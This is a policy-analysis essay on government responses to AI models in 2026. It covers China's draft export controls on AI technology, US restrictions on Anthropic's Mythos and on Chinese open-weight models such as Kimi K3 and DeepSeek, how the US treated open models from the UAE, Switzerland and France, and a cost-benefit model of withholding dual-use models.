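These are only proposals for now, but one part of the announcement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Exporters must now register with the ministry before they sell or license a listed technology abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. They must give the recipient, country, intended use and expected value, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registering is not the same as obtaining a licence. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list with such a requirement, and thinks the ministry wants better information before it decides what to license.

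### Would Kimi K3 be caught?

K3 would probably fail to reach the first threshold. By a common rule of thumb, the operations needed for training are about six times the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens the model reads. K3 uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it used, according to Tencent's technology news service, but Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion. With that many, K3 would have needed

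6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 operations,

or less than a quarter of the threshold. To reach 10^26, Moonshot would have had to use about 160 trillion tokens. This leaves out later stages of training, but ChinaTalk also reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October was thought to have crossed the line.

K3 easily passes the second test, with 2.78 trillion parameters. It may also pass the third, since it topped a coding leaderboard in July, although that test depends on its rank at the time of export. Passing one test is enough, so the draft would restrict models like K3.

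But the draft exempts AI technology that is already public, which includes K3's weights. The company kept its full training pipeline private, so it might still need a licence to give unpublished training code to a foreign partner.

A new model of the same size would face different rules depending on how it reached foreign users. The table combines the draft with the Commerce Ministry's published answers to questions about it.

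| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or paid online access | No licence |
| By downloading weights that are already public | No licence |
| By downloading newly published weights | Automatic licence for the developer |
| From the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| From a foreign company to which the developer supplies unpublished weights | Ordinary licence |

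An automatic licence means that the ministry should approve an application almost as soon as the company files it. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thinks it is unclear how this would work in practice, and expects that the paperwork could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Even if approval is quick, the developer would have to tell the government before publishing, and a future government could slow down an existing procedure more easily than it could introduce a new one.

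An early test of the temporary registration requirement came on 23 October, when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, a model based on K3, and promised to release its weights. Inc. Russia reported that nobody knew whether the new regime applied to this release. The weights were public by mid-November, since *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) lists the model among those whose published weights a researcher had analysed. The requirement did not stop the release, whether or not Moonshot registered.

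That analysis also shows that publishing weights can provide evidence of which chips a developer used. Will Depue, formerly of OpenAI, found traces in the model's weights of the random numbers with which training begins. The traces matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow companies to export to China. They don't reveal where the chips were, who owned them or whether Moonshot used them for the whole training run. But outsiders could look for the traces only because Moonshot had published the weights, so Chinese developers have a reason to stop publishing apart from Beijing's rules.

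### After the consultation closed

The ministries accepted comments until 15 November, and the new list was apparently still a draft in early December. On 1 December, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) described its final scope as undecided, and two days later Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) called it a proposal.

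The previous revision took about six months. The ministries published its draft on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and the final version on 15 July, according to CGTN's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). At the same pace, the AI controls would be final in late April 2027. One precedent is a weak guide, especially since the earlier revision dealt with simpler matters such as battery materials.

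The date matters because several larger models are on the way. *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 should have about three trillion parameters, and that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to about mid-2027. Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters. ChinaTalk notes that companies have an incentive to publish before the rules are final. If the American rule delays them past that point, they may also need a Chinese licence.

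### Misuse, bargaining power or keeping technology at home?

The Commerce Ministry says that terrorists or other hostile groups could use some of these technologies to attack infrastructure, and that the measures will help keep AI under human control. It also says they target no particular country.

This reason fits the hacking items well, since the draft would ban exports of the most dangerous tools and automatic licences would not be available for them. But it fits the controls on large models poorly. A criminal abroad could use a powerful Chinese model through its website without a licence, or download it after the developer had obtained an automatic one, while a foreign cloud company that could watch for misuse would face the stricter procedure. An export licence also would not help keep a model under control while it was running in China.

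The large-model controls make more sense as a way to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands. The registration rules focus on sales, licensing and foreign takeovers, and the same announcement covers solar panels, which raise no concerns about losing human control. Chinese analysts interviewed in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) spoke openly of preventing the outflow of core technologies. A commentary in the same state newspaper, *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, complained that American investment rules had led some funds to demand that Chinese companies leave China. One AI video software company had moved its whole team and technology to the United States.

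The government had already acted to prevent a similar loss of technology. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. The Commerce Ministry examined the deal, the country's main planning agency then led a security review, and the purchase was reversed. Under the draft, such a sale would need an export licence, and ChinaTalk concludes that a company could no longer escape Chinese control by moving abroad first. The purchase would have given Manus's technology to only one American company, yet Beijing treated it more harshly than it had treated models published for the whole world.

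The list could also be useful in negotiations. In 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, Beijing added algorithms to the list, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). This gave Beijing a say in any sale. China's controls on rare-earth metals are a more recent example. In October 2025 the Commerce Ministry defended new controls as a lawful response to the metals' military uses, then suspended them weeks later as part of a truce with Washington. By the cost test that courts and historians apply, China's willingness to trade the controls away suggests that they were partly meant to give it bargaining power.

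A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 reads the AI list the same way, arguing that China finally has leverage of its own. But large language models give China much less leverage than rare earths do, because American companies publish open models too and China can't take back the ones it has already released. Beijing also offered automatic licences for open releases, which it would hardly have done if it had mainly wanted leverage over foreign users.

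The motives seem to differ by item. Fear of misuse explains the controls on hacking tools well, while the desire to retain technology better explains those on large models, chip designs and takeovers. Bargaining power may have made the whole package more attractive.

Beijing's proposal matters for the spread hypothesis because it set the lightest procedure for the form of export that others can copy most easily. Washington had made a similar choice when it exempted open weights from the AI Diffusion Rule. Both governments worried more about a particular foreign company or country getting valuable technology than about everyone having it, though both may also have doubted that they could control open releases without harming their own developers.

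### Controls on safety tools

The draft also covers technology that protects people. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), developers would need a licence to export systems that detect AI-generated fakes with at least 98% accuracy and recall (the share of fakes they catch). The draft would ban the export of some detectors that reach only 95%, if they are meant to address risks from Chinese data crossing borders. AI that finds software flaws would need an export licence once it passes certain benchmarks, although defenders use it to repair systems before attackers get in.

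Security is one argument for these controls. A tool that finds flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and someone with a good detector of fakes can keep adjusting a fake until the detector misses it. It is harder to see a security reason for the ranking test, under which a large model could need a licence because it is among the ten safest in the world.

A developer could still publish a safety method in a paper, since the draft exempts AI research that is already public, and open-source releases of the licensed tools would be eligible for automatic licences. The greater risk is to private cooperation, such as a Chinese laboratory sharing an unpublished detector with a foreign laboratory. The ministry says it will make exports easier for joint research that uses foreign resources and for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has promoted, but those arrangements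 aren't in force yet.

### American models and chips in China

China restricts foreign AI at home more than the United States does. It screens models before public release, which limits private use (step 3). Washington has discussed such a limit on Chinese models but hasn't imposed one. The government's wish to control political content is a more obvious explanation for China's screening than hostility to foreign success, which can't be the whole explanation because Chinese models are screened too. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their models out of China by not offering their services there.

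Beijing has sometimes discouraged chip purchases that Washington was willing to allow. In July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume sales of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the chip. That November, Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. The government probably does believe in self-reliance, since these steps hurt Chinese developers who preferred Nvidia's products, but the steps also gave Huawei and other domestic chip makers guaranteed customers.

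Chinese officials also had reason to pay attention to Mythos. In early July a Shenzhen trade office reported in its weekly digest of trade measures that Washington had withdrawn its export order on Anthropic's models. Announcement 48 may be a more substantial reaction. It came four months after Washington issued that order, and it proposed controls on Chinese AI that finds software flaws or writes malicious code, the abilities that had worried American officials. If the two are connected, Beijing was copying an American policy as well as guarding against an American success. But the ministry named no American model, and Chinese developers were improving their own models' hacking abilities, so it might have proposed these controls without Mythos.

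## How large powers treat small developers and small states

Chomsky's argument about places like Grenada was that great powers dislike successes that others could copy, and dislike them most in weak countries. The reactions to DeepSeek and Moonshot can't test the second claim, because although both companies are tiny next to the American government, they are Chinese, and Washington may simply have been reacting to China. Developers in smaller or friendlier countries who published their own capable models are a better test.

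### Open models from smaller countries

| Developer | Open model | How good it was | What the United States or its companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, France | Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 | Level with GPT-3.5 by its own account, when GPT-4 was nine months old | Microsoft bought a small stake in February 2024 |
| Technology Innovation Institute, United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Falcon 180B, September 2023 | Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by its own account | Washington began to require licences for chip sales to the region |
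| MBZUAI (a university) and G42 (an AI company), UAE | K2 Think, September 2025 | Claimed to match much larger open models, which outsiders disputed | Washington approved a large chip sale to G42 ten weeks later |
| Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre | Apertus, September 2025 | Roughly level with Meta's open models of 2024 | No known reaction |
| LG, South Korea | K-EXAONE, around the start of 2026 | Seventh among open-weight models on one index, according to LG | Nvidia had promised the country over 260,000 chips in October 2025 |

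No government is known to have tried to stop any of these releases.

K2 Think, which comes from a small country, is probably the most useful case because its developers advertised it as an example to others. (It has nothing to do with Moonshot's Kimi models.) *K2-Think* (2025) claimed that a 32-billion-parameter model could match or beat far larger ones, including DeepSeek V3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In the launch announcement, AAP's *MBZUAI and G42 Launch K2 Think*, the developers predicted that ingenuity and collaboration, as well as size, would shape the future of AI reasoning.

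Washington did not punish G42 for K2 Think. On 19 November the Commerce Department let the company buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The approval wasn't a reward for the model either, since Saudi Arabia's Humain, which had published nothing as prominent, got the same number. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the department attached conditions on security and reporting and did not mention open models. Officials may also have seen little to fear in K2 Think, since researchers at ETH Zurich had objected that some of its test problems were in its training data and that the comparisons with other models were unfair.

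The chip licences of 2023 look more like support for Chomsky, but most of the countries they came to cover had no notable model. An earlier Falcon model topped Hugging Face's ranking of open models that spring, and by August Nvidia had disclosed that it needed licences to sell its best chips to some Middle Eastern customers. In October BIS extended the requirement to more than 40 countries, chosen because the United States saw a risk of diversion to China, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

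Switzerland had more trouble with Washington over trade than over AI. In August 2025 Trump put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, complaining about the US trade deficit with Switzerland. The Swiss language model Apertus came out less than a month later, with its training data and code as well as its weights. In November the two governments agreed to lower the tariff to 15%.

None of these models was among the world's best, so Washington's tolerance of them doesn't show that it would tolerate every open model from a small country. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a count by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, in which all 50 top-ranked models were American or Chinese.

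The gap is also hard to close. The cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to estimates that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. At that rate, a budget that covers a leading model today would cover only about 8% of one in two years (1 ÷ 3.5²). But better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability roughly every eight months, so in two years, matching today's best model would take about an eighth of the computing power it takes now. Small countries can therefore keep building good models that are somewhat out of date.

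The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) advises most governments to adapt existing open models, because national models built from scratch soon become obsolete. Ukraine is doing this with Google's Gemma. (The institute gets much of its funding from the founder of Oracle, which sells computing power to governments.) If small countries follow this advice, they will be customers of the large powers rather than competitors.

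### G42 and its Chinese partners

The UAE came under pressure over G42's ties to China, not over K2 Think. In 2023 G42 used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese companies, including TikTok's parent, ByteDance. That year it negotiated with BIS and agreed to reduce its presence in China or face possible punitive measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that "we cannot work with both sides". In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company.

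American officials used coercion, but they could also offer G42 the American chips it wanted. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* (Lim, 2024) reports that the White House adviser Tarun Chhabra welcomed the investment in G42 because it pushed out Huawei.

By then G42 had an AI success of its own, having helped publish Jais, an open Arabic and English model, in August 2023. But officials were probably reacting to its ties to China, as they said, and not to its models. They required G42 to give up Chinese suppliers and shares, whereas a government worried about copying would have asked it to stop publishing. After G42 agreed, it went on publishing models and got more American chips.

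G42's promise apparently didn't rule out Chinese weights. The first version of K2 Think was built on Alibaba's Qwen, almost two years after Xiao said he had to choose a side. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026), released the following January, was the university's first "fully sovereign" reasoning model. American officials may have objected to Qwen in private, but between the two releases they approved the chip sale. They may have worried less about downloaded weights, which don't tie G42 to Alibaba the way equipment would tie it to Huawei.

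### Malaysia's Huawei plan

On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI system that would run on Huawei's Ascend chips and offer a DeepSeek model. She said the country would deploy 3,000 of the chips by 2026. A day later her office retracted her remarks on Huawei without giving a reason, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025).

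It is unclear how much of the plan was real. Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack* describes a private cloud run by a Malaysian firm, Skyvast, initially with eight Huawei chips. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, Lim (2025) reports in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips*. Malaysia's government soon said it wasn't involved in the project, according to Ground News' *Malaysia backtracks on Huawei AI amid US-China chip war*.

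Nobody has published an American threat against Malaysia over the plan, but Malaysia had reasons to expect trouble. A week before Teo's speech, the Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" might break American export rules. It removed those words after Beijing protested. American officials were also pressing Malaysia to stop the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China and considering new limits on the country's own supply. Oracle and other American companies wanted to build large data centres there, so Malaysia had a lot to lose over a few Huawei servers.

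The warning concerned Huawei's hardware, so it would have applied equally if the Malaysian system had run a closed model. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, also saw the model as part of the problem, writing that "the full Chinese stack is here", meaning chips and software together. But he was worried about Chinese technology reaching Malaysia, and nobody suggested that Malaysia had invented something its neighbours would want to copy. Malaysia's inclusion among the five countries in the BIS rule of November 2026 also reflects the fear of diversion to China.

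### Persuading other governments

Washington also tried directly to turn other governments against Chinese models. The State Department's April 2026 message about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax was meant to warn of the risks of using distilled models and to prepare for "potential follow-up", according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). The reported passages did not threaten to penalize countries that ignored the warning, so the message was step 1 on the response scale.

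In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee recommended working with allies on lasting rules. In a joint report, they called China's open-weight releases a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on its technology. They also described break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The break-ins give South Korea its own security reason to consider such rules, though a hacker might have done the same with an American open model.

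American officials have sometimes criticised other countries' wish to build their own AI. Around the time of the June order against Anthropic, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and "synchronized mediocrity", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. He was promoting Pax Silica, an American-led group for AI and chip supply chains. Thirty-five countries had signed the group's declaration on AI.

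Helberg's remarks fit Chomsky's argument more closely than anything said to G42 or Malaysia, because he was attacking an idea that many countries were copying from one another. But he argued that their efforts would be mediocre, whereas Kissinger feared that Allende would succeed. A wish to sell American technology explains Helberg's remarks well enough, and they included no threat.

### The threat that named Mistral

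In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened European service companies with fees or restrictions in the American market. TechInformed reports that the office named nine companies: Accenture, DHL, Siemens, Spotify, Amadeus, Capgemini, Mistral, Publicis and SAP. Mistral had published Mistral Large 3, its largest open model at the time, two weeks earlier, so the timing might look suspicious.

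Mistral's inclusion was very unlikely to be a reaction to the model, since the list also named DHL, which delivers parcels, and Spotify, which streams music. According to Fortune (2025), the Trade Representative complained that European governments restricted American service providers through "discriminatory means". The European Union had just fined Elon Musk's social network X, and the European Commission replied that its rules applied equally to all companies. Mistral seems to have been on the list because it was a well-known European company that sold services to Americans. Fees on those services also wouldn't have stopped anyone from downloading its models.

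The threat did partly concern copying, since the Trade Representative warned that other countries pursuing an "EU-style strategy" would get similar treatment. Washington didn't want them to imitate the EU's success in setting rules for American technology companies. Officials said this openly about regulation, so they could presumably have said the same about an AI model if one had worried them.

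### What the June order changed

US limits on Anthropic's models in June 2026 hurt allies that had done nothing to provoke them. Companies using the models through large cloud services lost access at the same time as Anthropic's direct customers. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though the United States had not cut off its allies.

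The European Union stressed digital sovereignty again after the order. The UAE's assistant foreign minister, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy" through working with trusted partners, and that it was too early to tell what the order would mean. National AI programmes were already popular before the order. CNAS had published its index of them in April, and most of the G20 had set money aside for them. About 70% of the projects in the index had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American, so many of the programmes offer limited protection against an American order.

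The evidence on Chinese open weights is also mixed. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expected much of the world to prefer them "at least on the margin" after the order. One news article cites a Nikkei Asia report that American companies, including Airbnb and Uber, were rushing to Chinese models at about the time of the suspension. But Airbnb's chief executive had said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, so the order can't have been its original reason for using Chinese models. Other companies named in the article switched to save money. The Tony Blair Institute had put Chinese models at 50 to 60% of new open-model adoption in February, four months before the order. The order probably sped up a shift that low prices had begun, but nobody has measured by how much.

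Chinese weights don't fully protect a small state either. Washington may restrict which models US companies can host, and Beijing has since proposed licences for exporting new models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping lawful copies of the weights and the machines to run them, which they think would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. This wouldn't secure access to later models.

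### The case nobody has found

There is no known case of a large power coercing a small country or its developers because others might copy their AI success. The United States pressured G42 over its ties to China, pressured Malaysia over Chinese chips and smuggling, and threatened Mistral over European regulation. The nearest case is probably Beijing's reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus, since a large power stopped a small developer because of what it had built. But Beijing wanted to keep the technology from Meta, and had not objected to Manus setting an example for others.

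Suppose a Swiss laboratory with no Chinese partners announces that it will publish the weights of a model as good as the best American ones. Washington threatens to cut off the laboratory's supply of chips unless it keeps the weights private, but takes no action against an equally capable closed model from Canada. Officials write to each other that if the Swiss succeed, a dozen other countries will try the same. This would be convincing evidence that Washington wanted to stop other countries from following the Swiss example. If Washington objected to the Canadian model too, concern about danger would be a better explanation. If it dropped the threat once an American company bought the laboratory, commercial interest would explain the threat better.

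The lack of such a case is only moderate evidence against the hypothesis. No small country has published a model good enough to provoke one, and a developer that depends on American chips might hold a model back without being asked. Pressure could also be applied privately, since the public learned of G42's agreement only months after the company made it.

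## Which successes drew the strongest reactions

Washington put its most severe restrictions on two closed American models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and responded with milder measures to Chinese models that anyone could download. The spread hypothesis predicts the reverse, but the ranking changes if we also count measures officials considered but never adopted.

The table covers only the US federal government's responses, because otherwise differences between governments could look like differences between models. (Italy and South Korea went as far as step 3 against DeepSeek's app, for privacy reasons.) "Small" means small next to the leading AI companies, since every developer listed is small next to the US government. An official accusation counts as a warning (step 1). The scores leave out chip controls for now, and also measures with another obvious cause, such as the Pentagon's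 exclusion of Anthropic and the trade threat that named Mistral.

| Model | From a rival country? | Small developer? | Open or closed | Distance from the frontier | Strongest measure adopted | Strongest considered | Days to first measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Yes | Open | Level, by some claims | 2, bans on government use | 4, Entity List | 4 |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Yes | No | Mostly open | Somewhat behind | 1, FBI accusation | 3, draft rules on Chinese open models | No clear starting date |
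| Kimi K3 | Yes | Yes | Open after 11 days | Behind two American models, further behind in hacking | 1, accusation of distillation | 4, sanctions | 6 |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No | No | Closed | At the frontier | Between 3 and 4, licences for all foreign users | Nothing stronger known | A few |
| gpt-oss and other American open models | No | No | Open | Behind the best closed models | 0 | 3, in a 2024 review | No measure |
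| Mistral's open models | No | Yes | Open | Behind | 0 | None known | No measure |
| K2 Think (UAE) | No | Yes | Open | Well behind | 0 | None known | No measure |

The distances from the frontier are rough estimates. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So far K3 has met a milder response than R1, though it should have met a harsher one if closeness to the frontier decided the response. There has been less time to respond to K3, but that is only part of the reason, because the Navy and NASA both acted against DeepSeek within two weeks of R1's release.

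### Pairs that differ mainly in one feature

A developer's nationality seems to matter a great deal. DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss are both open-weight, and government testers compared them in September 2025. Congress then ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI, while the administration encouraged American open models. The privacy problem with DeepSeek's app can't fully explain the difference in treatment, since it doesn't affect downloaded copies of the models. But the testers also found DeepSeek's models much easier to hijack than the American ones, so the models differed in security as well as nationality.

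The United States has treated DeepSeek more harshly than Alibaba, a much larger Chinese company that also publishes its weights. A Department of Homeland Security order already keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian systems, but not Alibaba's Qwen, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Chomsky would expect the smaller company to get the harsher treatment, but Moonshot is also small, and its models face no such order. DeepSeek's sudden fame and popular app probably explain the difference better than its size does.

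R1 offers the clearest comparison of open and closed access because people could use the same model through DeepSeek's app or download it. Governments mostly acted against the app. Among American models, Washington restricted Mythos and Fable but not gpt-oss, though Mythos and Fable were also far more capable.

We most need to compare K3 with an equally good closed Chinese model. The closest is Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, whose weights the company has kept private. The US government is not known to have taken any measure aimed specifically at Qwen3-Max, but it did little about Alibaba's open models either.

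### How the ranking changes

| Model | Adopted measures only | Including measures considered | Adopted measures plus chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Between 3 and 4 | Between 3 and 4 | Between 3 and 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| American open models | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral and K2 Think | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If measures that were only considered are also counted, the two small Chinese developers of open models rank highest. This ranking fits the spread hypothesis better, but it fits fear of a Chinese rival equally well. Mistral and K2 Think both score zero, which suggests that openness alone was not a concern.

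Measures that were only considered are also weaker evidence. We know about most of them from unnamed officials, who may leak a plan to stop it or to make it look inevitable. DeepSeek has had almost two years to attract proposals, but K3 has had less than five months. The score for American open models comes from a Commerce Department review that found too little evidence to justify restrictions, which shows much less hostility than a list of companies awaiting sanctions.

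The last column assumes that R1 led to the licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, and that K3 led to the rule on remote computing in November 2026. The case for R1 is better, because companies installing DeepSeek's models had increased Chinese demand for the H20. The remote-computing rule came four months after Moonshot announced K3, and several other causes look stronger:

- The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, since 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).
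- The scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's ties to a former Megaspeed executive broke on 29 October. He resigned on 12 November, only days before the rule came out, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. (Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its board.) Rush Doshi, who had worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to this scandal, according to Voice of America's Ukrainian service.
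- BIS now maintains that its October 2023 rule already prohibited renting such chips to Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Few companies seem to have read it that way, but officials were plainly dealing with an old gap.

The rule also hurts Alibaba. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites the consultant Paul Triolo, who says that Alibaba and Moonshot rely more than other Chinese developers on foreign data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. We would expect a rule about chips to hurt both companies. K3 belongs at step 4 only if the rule would not exist without it, and there is little evidence for that.

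### Could a mild measure hide strong alarm?

Officials may be equally alarmed by a closed model and an open one but act only against the closed one, because they can't withhold weights that are already published. Anyone who judges their alarm by the measures they adopt will then underestimate their fear of open models.

The gap between what officials considered and what they did fits this explanation. The gap is three steps for K3 and two for R1. For Mythos and Fable, which Washington could restrict with one letter to Anthropic, officials are not known to have considered anything stronger than what they did. The Commerce Department's use of the Entity List also fits, because the department listed Megaspeed and six affiliates in November but had never listed DeepSeek or Moonshot. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's ability to get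 Nvidia chips, because the department had left out a designation that covers foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because other rules already cover the best chips and officials normally refuse licences for listed companies.

American AI companies can also withhold their models' answers. Better safeguards against distillation have contributed to the delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. In late November, the company instead released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that Zhipu says performs like models with two to three trillion. Withholding answers and chips may slow Chinese developers, but they can adapt to some extent.

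However, Washington also didn't take some easy steps. It could have enforced a ban on Kimi and Qwen in federal offices, since the Navy took only four days to tell its personnel not to use DeepSeek. Yet on 20 November two House committee chairmen were still urging the government to extend its restrictions beyond DeepSeek. Officials who were very alarmed but couldn't stop downloads should at least have banned the other models from federal offices. Perhaps only some officials were alarmed, or they weren't alarmed enough to risk a quarrel with Beijing. The government reportedly kept DeepSeek off the Entity List to avoid one.

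The response scale may also miss informal pressure of the kind one of Axios's sources expected in July. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that officials would create just enough regulatory risk to make regulated companies avoid Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. If he is right, Washington could greatly reduce the use of Chinese models without adopting anything above step 2. Nobody has yet shown that this has happened, and Chinese models were still popular with American developers in October.

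### Whom does withholding delay?

Strong alarm may also lead to a mild measure if officials think a ban would hurt their own side more than the rival. Commey's paper offers a way to think about this through the example of a developer whose model is useful for both attack and defence. The developer can keep the model under controlled access, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost none.

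If the developer withholds the model, others will look for a substitute. They may steal the weights, distil the model, build their own or download a foreign one. The variables that matter most are:

- *λ_S*, the rate at which sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, find a substitute;
- *λ_D*, the same rate for ordinary defenders, such as small companies and volunteer programmers;
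- *q*, how useful the model is to each group;
- *m*, the harm done by opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get;
- *I*, the one-time cost of a release that nobody can reverse.

The average wait for a substitute is 1/*λ* years. Commey's example uses 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which gives waits of about 13 and 17 months. The probability that a group has found a substitute after *t* years is

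1 − e^(−*λt*).

After one year this is about 61% for the sophisticated attackers and 50% for the defenders. Publishing the model immediately would raise both to 100%, a gain of about 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publication therefore helps the defenders more. In general, withholding the model gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over defenders exactly when *λ_S* is greater than *λ_D*.

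That doesn't mean the developer should publish. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes for the model, so publication gives them nearly its full benefit. If they would do enough harm, or if publication would do enough irreversible damage, controlled access is better even when it delays defenders more than anyone else.

Giving selected defenders early access is a compromise, but it helps only if they protect their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the model is public. If defenders finish at a rate of *μ* per year and the early-access period lasts *τ* years, the probability of this is

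*μ* / (*μ* + *λ_S*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ_S*)*τ*)).

With Commey's values of 2.5 for *μ* and 0.95 for *λ_S*, a one-year period works about 70% of the time. If attackers find substitutes twice as fast, the rate falls to about 56%. With slow defenders (*μ* = 0.5) and very fast attackers (*λ_S* = 4), the period works only 11% of the time.

Commey also compared the total benefits and harms of the four policies under 2,048 combinations of values. Publication with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and publication with almost no safeguards in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access was best in 32% of cases when Commey allowed a wider range of values, and in 8% when the range was narrower.

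All the values are illustrative, because nobody has measured how long attackers or defenders take to find substitutes. Commey also assumes that:

- each group's rate stays constant and the groups' searches are independent;
- a substitute is either good enough or useless;
- sophisticated attackers can remove any safeguards from published weights;
- the selected defenders don't leak the model.

The independence assumption seems particularly doubtful, since a release like K3 gives many people a substitute on the same day.

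Even so, the model helps explain the contrast between Mythos and K3. In June, the public had no substitute that matched Mythos at hacking, so restricting it could plausibly delay attackers. Washington can't delay China's access to K3, because a Chinese company made it. An American ban would mostly deprive Americans, including those who want to use K3 for defence. Commey finds that when a rival already has a substitute, withholding is worthwhile only if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse and lasting harm to outweigh what defenders lose. An American ban on K3 would be unlikely to meet that condition, since criminals could download the weights abroad.

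Chip controls can still reduce *λ_S* for the next generation of models by slowing their training. There is no evidence that officials used a model like Commey's, but it makes their choices look more sensible.

### Testing the American motives of 2026

The US campaign against Chinese models began before Moonshot announced K3. On 8 July, eight days before the announcement, Engadget covered a CNBC report that Washington wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese AI, which they were increasingly adopting to save money. Officials were evidently worried about adoption before there was a new capability to fear. The motive for the remote-computing rule is less clear, because the rule came out as Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology before such meetings, so the rule may have been partly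 a bargaining move.

A model's nationality seems to have drawn a stronger reaction than its openness. In August the White House exempted open models, including American ones, from testing before release, while the disclosure plan discussed in November would have covered only Chinese models.

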